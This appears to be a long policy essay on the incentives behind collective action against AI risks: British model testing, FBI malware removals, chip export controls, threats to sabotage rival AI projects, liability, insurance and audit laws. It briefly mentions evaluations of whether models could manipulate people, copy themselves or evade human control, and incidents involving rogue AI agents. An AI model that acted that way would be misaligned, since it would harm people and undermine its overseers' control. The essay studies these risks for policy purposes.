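Britain has taken one of the mildest steps. Its AI Security Institute examines leading models before and after companies release them. The institute says its funding is £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff, who study how much a model can help with a cyberattack, how well safeguards prevent misuse, and whether a model could manipulate people, copy itself or evade human control. By December 2025, it had tested more than 30 models.

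If Britain's AI Security Institute finds a weak safeguard and the developer repairs it, the repair protects potential victims in every country, including many who pay no British taxes. The institute also gives away much of its testing software, and released more of it in June 2026. But Britain keeps some of the benefit for itself. The institute sees models before the public does and briefs British and allied governments on what it finds, an advantage like that of a government with spies in a terrorist group. This advantage may explain why Britain funds the institute, since the country has no obvious reason to expect more harm from AI than other rich countries do.

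Testing is close to the best-shot case, because one careful examination of a model serves everyone and a second adds less. Other governments therefore have a reason to leave the work to Britain, though some do contribute. The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, and new partners brought its budget to £27 million in February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute.

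HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that the government announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026. The Treasury did not say over what period the money would be spent, but over three years it would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60 per cent. The government also promised £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models.

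The same package included £130 million for hardening, with £60 million for AI-based cyber defences and £70 million for a centre that will look for flaws in British infrastructure and the wider economy. Professional Security's *Budget comments* also reports £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. Britain is paying for both protective action and hardening, as the models predict for a party that does not have to choose between them.

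On October 22, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The flaws showed the need for hardening. Each shutdown protected only the site's owner and users.

Testing is also limited because the institute is not a regulator. It depends on developers to give it access and to act on its findings, and more money would not change that. A developer that refuses can still release a dangerous model, however thoroughly Britain has tested other companies' models.

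### Removing malware from private computers

American police have gone further and changed other people's computers without asking the owners. These operations began before AI-enabled attacks were a serious concern, so they are a precedent rather than a response to AI.

In August 2024, the FBI obtained the first of nine warrants to delete PlugX, a spying program used by Chinese state-backed hackers. By January 3, 2025, it had removed the program from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice. The department credits French police and the French security company Sekoia.io with leading the international operation and finding the way to remove the program. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that Sekoia.io's method also reached 5,539 internet addresses in ten countries. The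 countries could all use the same method, but each had to authorise its use at home.

In April 2026, the FBI changed the settings of thousands of home and office routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked to steal passwords. The campaign had reached about 120 countries, according to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*, but the FBI acted only on routers in the United States. In November, American authorities removed the program Gootloader from more than 100 servers. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains* (Phillips, 2026) reports that officials blamed Gootloader for attacks on at least 44 American victims with ransomware, which locks data and demands payment.

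How much other countries gained depended on how the attackers used the hijacked devices. In an operation announced in February 2024, the FBI cleaned routers that Russian intelligence had turned into what the US Department of Justice calls a global espionage platform. The United States paid for that operation, which protected targets abroad. The April 2026 operation helped Americans more directly, because the hijacked routers exposed other devices on the same networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*. The United States had good reason to act without waiting for others, since much of the benefit was at home and it didn't need foreign consent.

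The benefit may not last. The first operation did not stop the Russian unit, which used both sets of hijacked routers, each from a different manufacturer. The unit may have switched to the second set after losing the first, but it had been attacking the second since at least 2024, so the two campaigns may have overlapped. Deleting malware also leaves the underlying flaw in place unless somebody repairs it. In 2021, the FBI removed attackers' back doors from hundreds of Microsoft email servers but did not fix the flaws that had let the attackers in.

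These operations rely on a 2016 change to federal court rules that lets one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in many districts. Civil-liberties groups and Senator Ron Wyden opposed the change. The US Constitution requires a warrant to describe the particular place that police will search, and critics doubt that a warrant for thousands of unnamed computers does so. The owners, who are victims rather than suspects, usually learn of the search too late to object, and some may never find out. In the PlugX case, officials obtained permission to delay public disclosure from August until January, according to The Record.

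The Justice Department responds that it had court approval, tested its commands beforehand and did not collect the content of anyone's communications. The router changes were also reversible. These precautions reduce the harm an operation might do, but they don't give the routers' owners a choice. There is a practical reason for secrecy, since a public warning would also alert the hackers.

AI could make the objections more serious. If attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours, a government may want to repair the flaw on every exposed computer, not just delete malware from infected ones. Few owners would object to losing a spying program, but a hasty change to working software could disable a hospital's records system. The authority to make such changes also ends at the border, so an American judge cannot authorise repairs in the other countries that the Russian campaign reached.

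### Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It wants to slow China's military use of AI and preserve its own technological lead. These restrictions openly harm another state, unlike the removal of malware.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a different case for controls in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They want to keep advanced chips from terrorists and small hostile states, much as governments restrict enriched uranium. A model's ability closely tracks the computing power used to train it, and officials can count chips because they are physical objects. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes licences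 that record every resale, more inspections, and chips that report their location.

Their argument is stronger for training models than for using them. A terrorist group without thousands of chips could not train a leading model, but it could download an open-weight one and run it on far less hardware. Chip controls would therefore do little to stop an attacker who turns to an open-weight model after losing an account with a commercial developer.

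American chipmakers bear much of the cost in lost sales. If the controls keep dangerous systems from terrorists, everyone benefits, but a lead over China benefits mainly the United States and its allies. This private benefit gives the United States a reason to act first, but it also leads China to see the controls as an attack on its economy rather than a public good.

The United States could not control the supply alone, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the essential machines. Under American pressure, both governments introduced their own restrictions in 2023, even though this reduced their companies' sales. A single supplier outside the arrangement could have undone much of its effect, just as one bank can undermine an asset freeze by accepting the money.

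China retaliated by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, in 2023 and several rare earths in 2025. It also supported its own chipmakers and discouraged companies from buying some of the weaker chips that the United States still allowed. If that policy succeeds, future American controls will have less effect.

The United States has since loosened its own restrictions. In May 2025, the Trump administration withdrew a worldwide licensing system before companies had to comply with it. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. Taking a share of the proceeds gives the government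 a financial reason to approve sales, which works against using the controls for protection.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect a more forceful response to AI itself, in which states threaten to disable any rival project that seems likely to produce superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other.

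Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that races for superintelligence and succeeds. It could lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, or keep control, in which case it may be able to dominate its rivals and even overcome their nuclear deterrents. Either way, rivals have a reason to stop the project. They think rivals could do so, because the data centres are too large to hide easily and very hard to defend. A state that expects rivals to disable its project has little reason to begin the race, so the threat may work without anybody carrying it out.

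This is deterrence by threat, but the threatened attack would come before the project had harmed anyone. If a state carried out the attack and removed a danger to everyone, that would be protective action. The racing state could respond by hardening its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. They also warn that hardening could alarm rivals and provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

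Whether the threat works depends on what the racing state would lose. Suppose it gains *G* if nobody interferes and loses *L*, compared with not racing, if a rival disables its project. It is better off not racing only if the chance of sabotage exceeds

*G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance must exceed 90 per cent. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) report an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues that a state that gives up its project loses much the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. If so, *L* may be little more than the money wasted before the attack, and even a very likely attack might not deter a determined state.

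Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the state races anyway. The state would have to spend some of its research money on defence, and it might choose less dangerous methods if rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous ones. If it rejected every demand for inspection, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that threats can slow a race, but it is weaker than the original claim that states would not dare to start one.

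### Red lines, hidden projects and escalation

For a threat to deter, the other side must also know what to avoid. Several critics argue that the proposal has no clear red line, meaning a step in AI development that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at the point where AI systems design their successors without human help. David Abecassis objects that this process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the process would take months to years in most projections, and that inspections could support earlier red lines.

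They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid. A national blackout is also easier to recognise than the moment when AI research becomes fully automatic. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 found research speeding up while people still directed the work. If the change continues gradually, two governments could disagree for months about whether a company had crossed the line.

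Hidden projects make deterrence harder. Jason Ross Arnold warns that states may not see a rival's progress and that sudden advances could surprise them. Rehman and colleagues fear that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both dangers exist but say the AI race causes them and that they would exist without their proposal. They want states to inspect one another's data centres so that states do not have to rely on spying.

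Even when a data centre is visible by satellite, its purpose may be hard to judge, because one used to train a dangerous model can look much like one used to answer customers' questions. Suppose one large data centre in 20 contains a dangerous project, and intelligence agencies identify 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the others. If a state attacked every data centre its agencies flagged, about two-thirds of its targets would be ordinary data centres.

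An attack could start a war whether or not it resulted from such a mistake. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercion begins with the state that seeks total dominance, and that threatening its project is self-defence. To limit escalation, they recommend that states agree beforehand on what different responses mean, start with the least violent ones and keep data centres away from cities.

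Hendrycks and Khoja are inconsistent about whether a state needs to know who sabotaged it. When critics say that it may not know, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this does not matter, because the fear of losing the project is enough to deter. Elsewhere, they say that a mild early attack can signal to a state that it has crossed a line. But a state that doesn't know who attacked it, or even that anyone did, may not understand the message. It might also blame the wrong country.

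### Which state would strike?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its AI project if any rival finds the risk unacceptable. This assumes that at least one endangered state will pay for an attack on the project and accept the retaliation, though each might prefer that another state do it.

The danger from dominance would probably fall on some states much more than others. If an American project threatened China's security more than anyone else's, China would strike alone if it expected to avoid more harm than it risked by striking, including the risk of nuclear war. The danger from losing control is more evenly shared. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even America's allies would have reason to worry, but they would be among the least likely to attack. This danger therefore looks more like a volunteer's dilemma.

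Suppose three states would each benefit from a successful attack, any one of them could carry it out, and the attacker's losses would be half its benefit. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance that at least one attacks is about 65 per cent. By the formula above, that would deter a racing state only if its gain from success were less than about 1.8 times its loss from sabotage. If the attacker's losses were a tenth of its benefit, the chance would be 97 per cent, enough to deter a racing state whose gain was up to 30 times its loss. The threat is therefore least credible when the attacker would face severe retaliation, as it would from a nuclear power.

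These numbers come from a model that predicted students' choices badly when one player had an obvious reason to act. They also leave out an endangered state's option to speed up its own AI project, which brings it military and commercial benefits even if the others gain nothing. Like hardening in the earlier games, this may be more attractive than acting against the common danger. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might instead prefer war if it had no other way to stop a rival.

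When many states could attack and each judges the evidence for itself, the most alarmed may also attack a harmless project, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. States could reduce this risk by deciding together. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies voting rules for a coalition that jointly owns a deterrent and must decide whether to retaliate. The following example applies the same arithmetic to four states deciding whether to sabotage an AI project. Each votes to sabotage a dangerous project 80 per cent of the time and a harmless one 10 per cent of the time.

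| Votes needed | Chance of striking a dangerous project | Chance of striking a harmless project |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 34% |
| Two | 97% | 5% |
| Three | 82% | 0.4% |
| Four | 41% | 0.01% |

The first row also describes four states that act separately and ignore the consequences. Requiring a second vote removes most of the mistaken attacks and weakens the threat of attack very little. In simulations of four-member coalitions, Aambø found that majority rule usually gave the best balance and that leaving the decision to one member worked worst. But the model assumes that members vote honestly and form their judgements independently, and states that share intelligence do not judge independently. No such coalition exists yet. China and Russia would have to trust each other a great deal to let a vote decide whether either could attack the United States.

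### What happened to nuclear programmes

States have faced a similar choice about rivals' nuclear programmes. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both feared a nuclear China, but neither was willing to accept the consequences of stopping it. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's programme in 1963 and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. The Soviets were not interested, the United States did not strike alone, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. In 1969, a Soviet official asked an American diplomat how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack either.

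By contrast, two countries attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iran bombed it in September 1980, early in its war with Iraq, and did little damage. Israel destroyed it on June 7, 1981. Israel had more reason than most countries to fear an Iraqi bomb, so its decision fits the prediction about the hardest-hit party. Other countries that feared Iraq did not have to take part, and some condemned Israel's attack. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously.

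In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied when states attacked nuclear programmes, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to do so when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies differed widely. All three are signs that a state feels threatened, so the results support the idea that states with the most to lose are readier to act. But the study counts serious consideration along with attacks, and many of the attacks came during wars already under way. It is therefore weaker evidence of whether a threatened state will start a conflict, and it does not test whether one state waits for another to strike.

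The benefit of the Osirak attack is also in doubt. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the attack and began a secret one in response. The attack did force Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb a decade later, when the Gulf War interrupted the work. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with the reactor intact. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel bore the burden of an attack that may have increased the danger to everyone, including itself.

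On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme, again without waiting for others. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel over the following days. The United States joined on June 22 and bombed three sites, including an enrichment plant inside a mountain that Israel's bombs could not reach. The hardest-hit party began alone but needed a stronger ally for part of the attack. Neighbouring and European states that also opposed an Iranian bomb left the fighting to Israel and the United States.

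An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. As in Iraq, the attack damaged known facilities but made it harder to see what the country did next. An attack on a data centre could similarly drive a rival to move its work somewhere less visible.

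Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Years of threats did not stop Iran from enriching uranium, which is a poor sign for deterrence. But the threats may have helped keep Iran from taking the final steps towards a bomb, since American intelligence agencies judged in early 2025 that it was not building one. Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Iran in 2025 had nuclear weapons to retaliate with when it was attacked. The United States and China both do, so an attack on either country's AI projects is much less likely than these two cases suggest.

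### Giving rivals less reason to strike

A state can also make an attack less likely by reassuring its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. They do not assume that AI would give the United States that power. A rival's fear of it could be enough to cause a war.

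An aggressive state would make the same promises as a peaceful one. Suppose avoiding a war now is worth 50 to either state, and the aggressive state expects to gain another 100 by overpowering its rivals later. The peaceful state would pay at most 50 to reassure its rivals, but the aggressive one would pay up to 150. Spending money therefore can't prove that a state is peaceful, because the aggressive state can always match it. Patell and Guest conclude that a promise is more convincing when breaking it carries a penalty. In this example, a penalty above 100 would remove the aggressive state's reason to break its promise.

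Breaking a public promise carries this kind of penalty because it damages a government's reputation. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would have less need of a good reputation. Patell and Guest suggest a more concrete penalty, in which the United States would leave valuable property with a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. For instance, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival.

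Such a deposit might still be too small, because wealth that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country with powerful AI. That country might also be able to take its property back by force. Its intentions can change too. A rival might trust the current president but not the next one, or might expect anyone with so much power to become more aggressive.

The United States could instead try to make an attack impossible by building AI systems that cannot or will not help with one. Developers do not yet know how to make a model refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that the known systems had these limits and that no secret system lacked them. A system that helped only with ordinary science might still produce discoveries with military uses.

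Patell and Guest suggest more modest steps that are available now: regular diplomacy, respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and a greater role for Congress in decisions to use force. The Trump administration maintained that it did not need congressional approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran, though some members of Congress disagreed. Unless the law changes, a rival may therefore doubt that Congress would restrain a president with a new weapon.

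None of these steps would reassure a rival that was certain of American dominance and hostile intent, but they could matter to one that was unsure. Suppose a rival would lose 1,000 if the United States overpowered it and 80 if it attacked first, and that its attack would certainly stop the project. The rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can make such dominance possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then attack. Its expected loss from waiting is 100, so it strikes. If modest measures reduce its estimate of the chance of an American attack to 30 per cent, the expected loss falls to 75 and it waits. If the rival were certain of American dominance, that estimate would have to fall below 8 per cent for it to wait.

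This kind of restraint addresses only the fear of domination. A rival that expects American developers to lose control of their system has just as much reason to strike, even if the government's intentions are peaceful. To reassure that rival, the United States would have to let outsiders examine how safely the developers work. Developers might resist out of concern that rivals could use the details to speed up their own work, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's evidence.

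## Which incentives make action more likely?

A party acts against a shared threat when acting pays better than its best alternative. Let *b* be its own benefit from acting, *c* the cost, and *h* what it would gain by only hardening its defences. It acts when

*b* − *c* > *h*.

A payment, a law or a promise can encourage action by raising *b*, lowering *c* or lowering *h*. It can also change what a party expects the others to do, which matters whenever that party's benefit depends on the others' actions.

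### Paying somebody else to act

In the simplest counterterrorism game, acting costs a party 6 and gives each of the two parties 4, so neither acts and both get 0. If one pays the other 3 to act, the actor ends with 4 − 6 + 3 = 1 and the payer with 4 − 3 = 1. Any payment between 2 and 4 leaves both better off than if neither acts.

If both parties can harden, one can still pay the other to act, but the price is higher. In the earlier illustration, both hardened and ended with −2. A party that acted instead would get −6, so it would want more than 4 to act. The other would pay up to 8, because the action would raise its payoff from −2 to 6.

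Such deals are rare partly because parties hide what they would pay. Suppose the actor in the first game knows only that its action is worth between 0 and 8 to the other party, with every value equally likely. If it can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it does best to ask for 5. The other party accepts 37.5 per cent of the time, but a deal could benefit both 75 per cent of the time, so half of the worthwhile deals fail.

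With more beneficiaries, each can also wait for another to pay. Suppose three other parties would each gain 4 and any of them could cover the missing 2. They then face a volunteer's dilemma, and by the earlier formula nobody pays 35 per cent of the time. If twenty parties would each gain 0.5, they would gain 10 in total, but none would pay 2 alone.

Paying a developer to hold back a dangerous model also gives others a reason to start building one. Paying for repairs is safer in this respect.

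Cost sharing worked in Kass and colleagues' laboratory game only when it was generous. The nearest equivalent in AI is Anthropic's support for open-source maintainers, which consists mostly of credits. These lower the cost of writing a fix but do not pay for the volunteer's time. Maintainers have patched more flaws since the programme began, but nobody has measured how much of the increase is due to the credits.

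### Making developers pay for harm to others

Liability raises *b*, because a developer that must compensate its victims gains more by preventing the harm. Expert opinion suggests a wide gap between those vulnerable to AI risks and those responsible for addressing them, which liability could help close. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's anonymous answers during the process. The experts judged AI users and the general public highly or extremely vulnerable to almost all of 24 risks, but at most moderately responsible for addressing them. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged developers themselves moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, regulation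 and reputational damage.

A hospital patient has a great deal to lose from a cyberattack but no means of preventing one. This is a problem for the theory that the hardest-hit party acts because it has the most to lose. The experts put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 21 per cent if nothing changed and 12 per cent with practical precautions. These estimates are opinions. The ratings of responsibility are hard to interpret because they combine a party's duty to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm, so a high rating does not mean that the party should bear the whole cost.

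Liability can give a developer a financial reason to adopt a safeguard, but the developer's ability to pay limits the effect. For example, a safeguard might cost $50 million a year and lower the annual chance of a $20 billion disaster from 2 to 1 per cent, which prevents $200 million of expected harm a year. If the developer would bear only $1 billion of the damage, the safeguard saves it an expected $10 million a year, which is less than the cost. If a court would make it pay for all the damage, the expected saving rises to $200 million, and the safeguard is worth buying. But if the developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the full damages, the saving is smaller. A developer that would go bankrupt after paying $4 billion saves only $40 million, which is again less than the cost.

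Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examined whether leading AI developers could pay for the harm they might cause. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. He estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion, and found that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could pay that much themselves, while many start-ups probably could not. The start-ups' finances have changed a great deal since then. He was surprised to conclude that bankruptcy was not the main problem. He gives more weight to the race for customers, to safety research that rivals can use for free, and to overconfident founders. Founders who fear falling behind next month may give little thought to an unlikely lawsuit, even a very large one.

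A developer's incentive to act also depends on the legal standard. Under a negligence rule, courts in practice compare a company's precautions with those of its industry, so a developer that does what its rivals do is fairly safe from liability. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, which gives it a reason to do more than its rivals. Under either rule, a victim has to trace the harm to a developer, which is difficult when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines. Liability also gives a developer no reason to repair a library that criminals are attacking with another company's model.

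Trout found virtually no relevant case law or record of losses, so the effect of liability on AI developers remains unmeasured. American policy is also unsettled. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a government task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. The task force was announced on October 4 and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report would be due in early February 2027.

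### Insurance and the hardest-hit party

Insurance can turn harm spread among many parties into a large loss for one. Suppose five developers each expect to pay $10 million in claims because of a weakness they share, and that repairing it would cost $30 million. None of them pays for the repair. If a single insurer covers all five, it expects to pay $50 million in claims, so it saves $20 million by paying for the repair. Five competing insurers with one customer each would have no more reason to act than the developers had.

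Trout makes a similar argument about safety research and cites work on Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. But insurance also gives customers less reason to be careful (moral hazard). Insurers can respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging risky customers more, inspecting them, or refusing to cover those who don't take basic precautions. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts prevent more harm than the added carelessness causes.

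Trout thinks an insurance requirement would achieve little if it made many AI companies carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete on price and wait to learn about the risks from losses, and the largest developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. He would instead require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and bar captives.

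Nobody sells such a policy. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for 6 to 10 per cent of that amount a year, but he expects the market to fail much above $500 million. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year. Trout therefore wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government would make insurers provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

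Trout's model is the American nuclear industry. Its mutual insurer accepts only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants, and the inspections affect what each member pays. Plant owners built this system after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged the whole industry's reputation. They already had liability insurance, and a 1975 change in the law made them share the cost of one another's worst accidents, but neither had led them to police one another. Trout infers that mutuals work better than ordinary insurers and that premiums paid in advance work better than bills sent after a disaster. The history also fits a simpler explanation, that owners cooperated because an accident had frightened them and a federal regulator could revoke their licences.

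Even a good insurer would leave much of the problem unsolved, because $2 billion of cover would pay for only a tenth of the $20 billion disaster in the example above. Insurers have also mispriced some risks they had not thought of, such as terrorism before September 11, 2001. Trout replies that governments did not foresee those attacks either, and that an insurer can require basic precautions as a condition of cover even when it cannot price a company's risk exactly. His argument about AI insurance rests on theory and comparisons with other industries.

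### When shared information makes things worse

Developers and governments often recommend sharing information about attackers, but whether this helps depends on how the recipients use it. In *The calculus of dissent*, Sandler and Lapan (1988) modelled terrorists choosing between two targets that each decide alone how much to protect themselves. They found that better information about the terrorists' preferences can make the outcome less efficient if the targets do not coordinate. In some cases, perfect information leaves the targets with no stable outcome.

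A simple contest shows how this can happen. A gang will do damage *D* to one of two firms, whose spending on defence is *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>. The chance that it attacks the first firm is

*a*<sub>2</sub><sup>*r*</sup> / (*a*<sub>1</sub><sup>*r*</sup> + *a*<sub>2</sub><sup>*r*</sup>),

where *r* is larger when the firms know better what puts the gang off. In equilibrium, each firm spends *rD*/4. Suppose *D* is $10 million and *r* is 1, so a firm with twice its neighbour's defences has a one-in-three chance of being the victim. Each firm then spends $2.5 million. Now both learn what the gang looks for, and a firm that doubles its neighbour's defences can cut its chance to one in four. This makes *r* about 1.6, and each firm spends about $4 million. Since their defences are still equal, each still has an even chance of being attacked. The information has cost them about $3 million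 and prevented no damage.

If *r* is above 2, no pair of spending levels is stable. Each firm tries to spend slightly more than the other, until one gives up and accepts the attack. The other then cuts its own spending, and the contest starts again.

Information that lets recipients weaken the threat itself has the opposite effect. If one firm tells the other which flaw the gang exploits, the two can have it repaired for everyone. If an AI developer tells its rivals how to recognise the gang's accounts, the rivals can close those accounts too, which leaves the gang fewer places to go. A report that only explains which companies the gang avoids raises the gain from hardening, *h*, so it may make action less likely.

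Developers may keep even useful reports to themselves. In the earlier example, a developer lost $500 by sharing a report that was worth $2,000 to each of four rivals. If all five share one report each, every developer gains $7,500. They can sustain this sharing by excluding any developer that takes reports without giving any. But the excluded developer then receives no warnings, and attackers may turn to its model.

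Companies also worry that regulators will see cooperation between rivals as a cartel, or that a victim's lawyers will use a shared report against them. Legal protection reduces these risks. The American Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share technical signs of an attack. Congress let it lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025, so companies could not rely on it. The law does not obviously cover a report that someone tried to use a model to design a biological weapon.

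Legal protection for sharing a report makes developers more open, but it goes too far if it also excuses the harm described in the report, because that removes the benefit of liability. The effect of such protection is hard to measure because companies share most of this information privately.

### Promises that depend on what others do

A party may be willing to act only if others do. In the first counterterrorism game, both sides get 2 when both act, and a side that lets the other act alone gets 4. If they play repeatedly and each stops acting for good once the other fails to act, free riding brings 4 once and nothing afterwards, so both do better by continuing to act when the chance of another round is above 50 per cent. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators is similar, although matching doesn't require a threat to stop.

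The hardest-hit party has more trouble making its action conditional on others' help. When the United States was the favourite target, it gained 2 by striking alone and 6 if the European Union joined in. If the United States could bind itself to strike only with European help, the European Union would join, because it would get 2 for joining and 0 for staying out. But the European Union knows that the United States would rather have 2 than 0 and will strike anyway, so it can stay out and get 4.

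Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers have planned how to prevent disasters but not how to respond together when prevention fails. Preparing a joint response benefits many people, but the burden falls on those who slow down, limit a release or keep spare capacity ready. Some existing commitments also have unhelpful conditions. Mengesha notes that Anthropic would allow itself to lower required safeguards if another developer reached the same capability level without them. Such a clause can discourage a careless rival only if the rival would suffer from Anthropic's lower safeguards; otherwise, it just allows a second developer to operate with weaker safeguards.

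Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans for specific emergencies. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would look for gaps and incompatible plans. A company could earn access to public computing power or government contracts with a good plan, and could forfeit a bond if it failed to act as promised.

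The bond is probably more important than the disclosure. Mengesha cites Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments to show that cooperation collapses when parties are unsure about a threshold and about one another's responses. But the players in those experiments announced what they would contribute, and most broke their word when the threshold was very uncertain. Once a group had passed 100 chips, a €1 chip returned only €0.20 to its buyer, so a bond of more than €0.80 per missing chip would have made keeping the pledge worthwhile. If an inspector noticed only half the missing chips, the bond would have to exceed €1.60 per missing chip.

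Players who had to post a bond might also have pledged less. Mengesha acknowledges that companies could file plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, and that filing could give everyone false confidence. The registry is an untested proposal.

### Audits, fines and the White House accord

A fine makes inaction more expensive. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Spending €50 million on a required safeguard would save it money on average if omitting the safeguard carried more than about an 8 per cent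 chance of the maximum fine.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Its fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine, even if it were certain, would not persuade a company to spend $50 million on protective measures, so the law will probably influence developers mainly through the information it makes public. Customers and insurers can compare the published plans, and each developer can see whether its rivals are also taking precautions.

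Audits can raise the chance that somebody notices a missing safeguard. If an audit law such as Illinois's raised it from 10 to 50 per cent, a $10 million fine would deter as much as a $50 million fine at the old odds. Rules that bind every developer also encourage caution, because a careful company loses fewer customers to careless ones. But these laws mainly cover a developer's own models and do not pay anybody to repair shared code. It is too early to know whether they have changed what developers spend on safety, since the European powers are only four months old and the New York law is not yet in force.

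Six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. They promised to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also promised to hire outside auditors and have a committee of independent directors review the results. The accord has no fines and, according to Baker Botts, no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

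On December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim for the board committees to meet by then. A named auditor and a deadline are easier to check than the general promises in the August letter on cyber defence.

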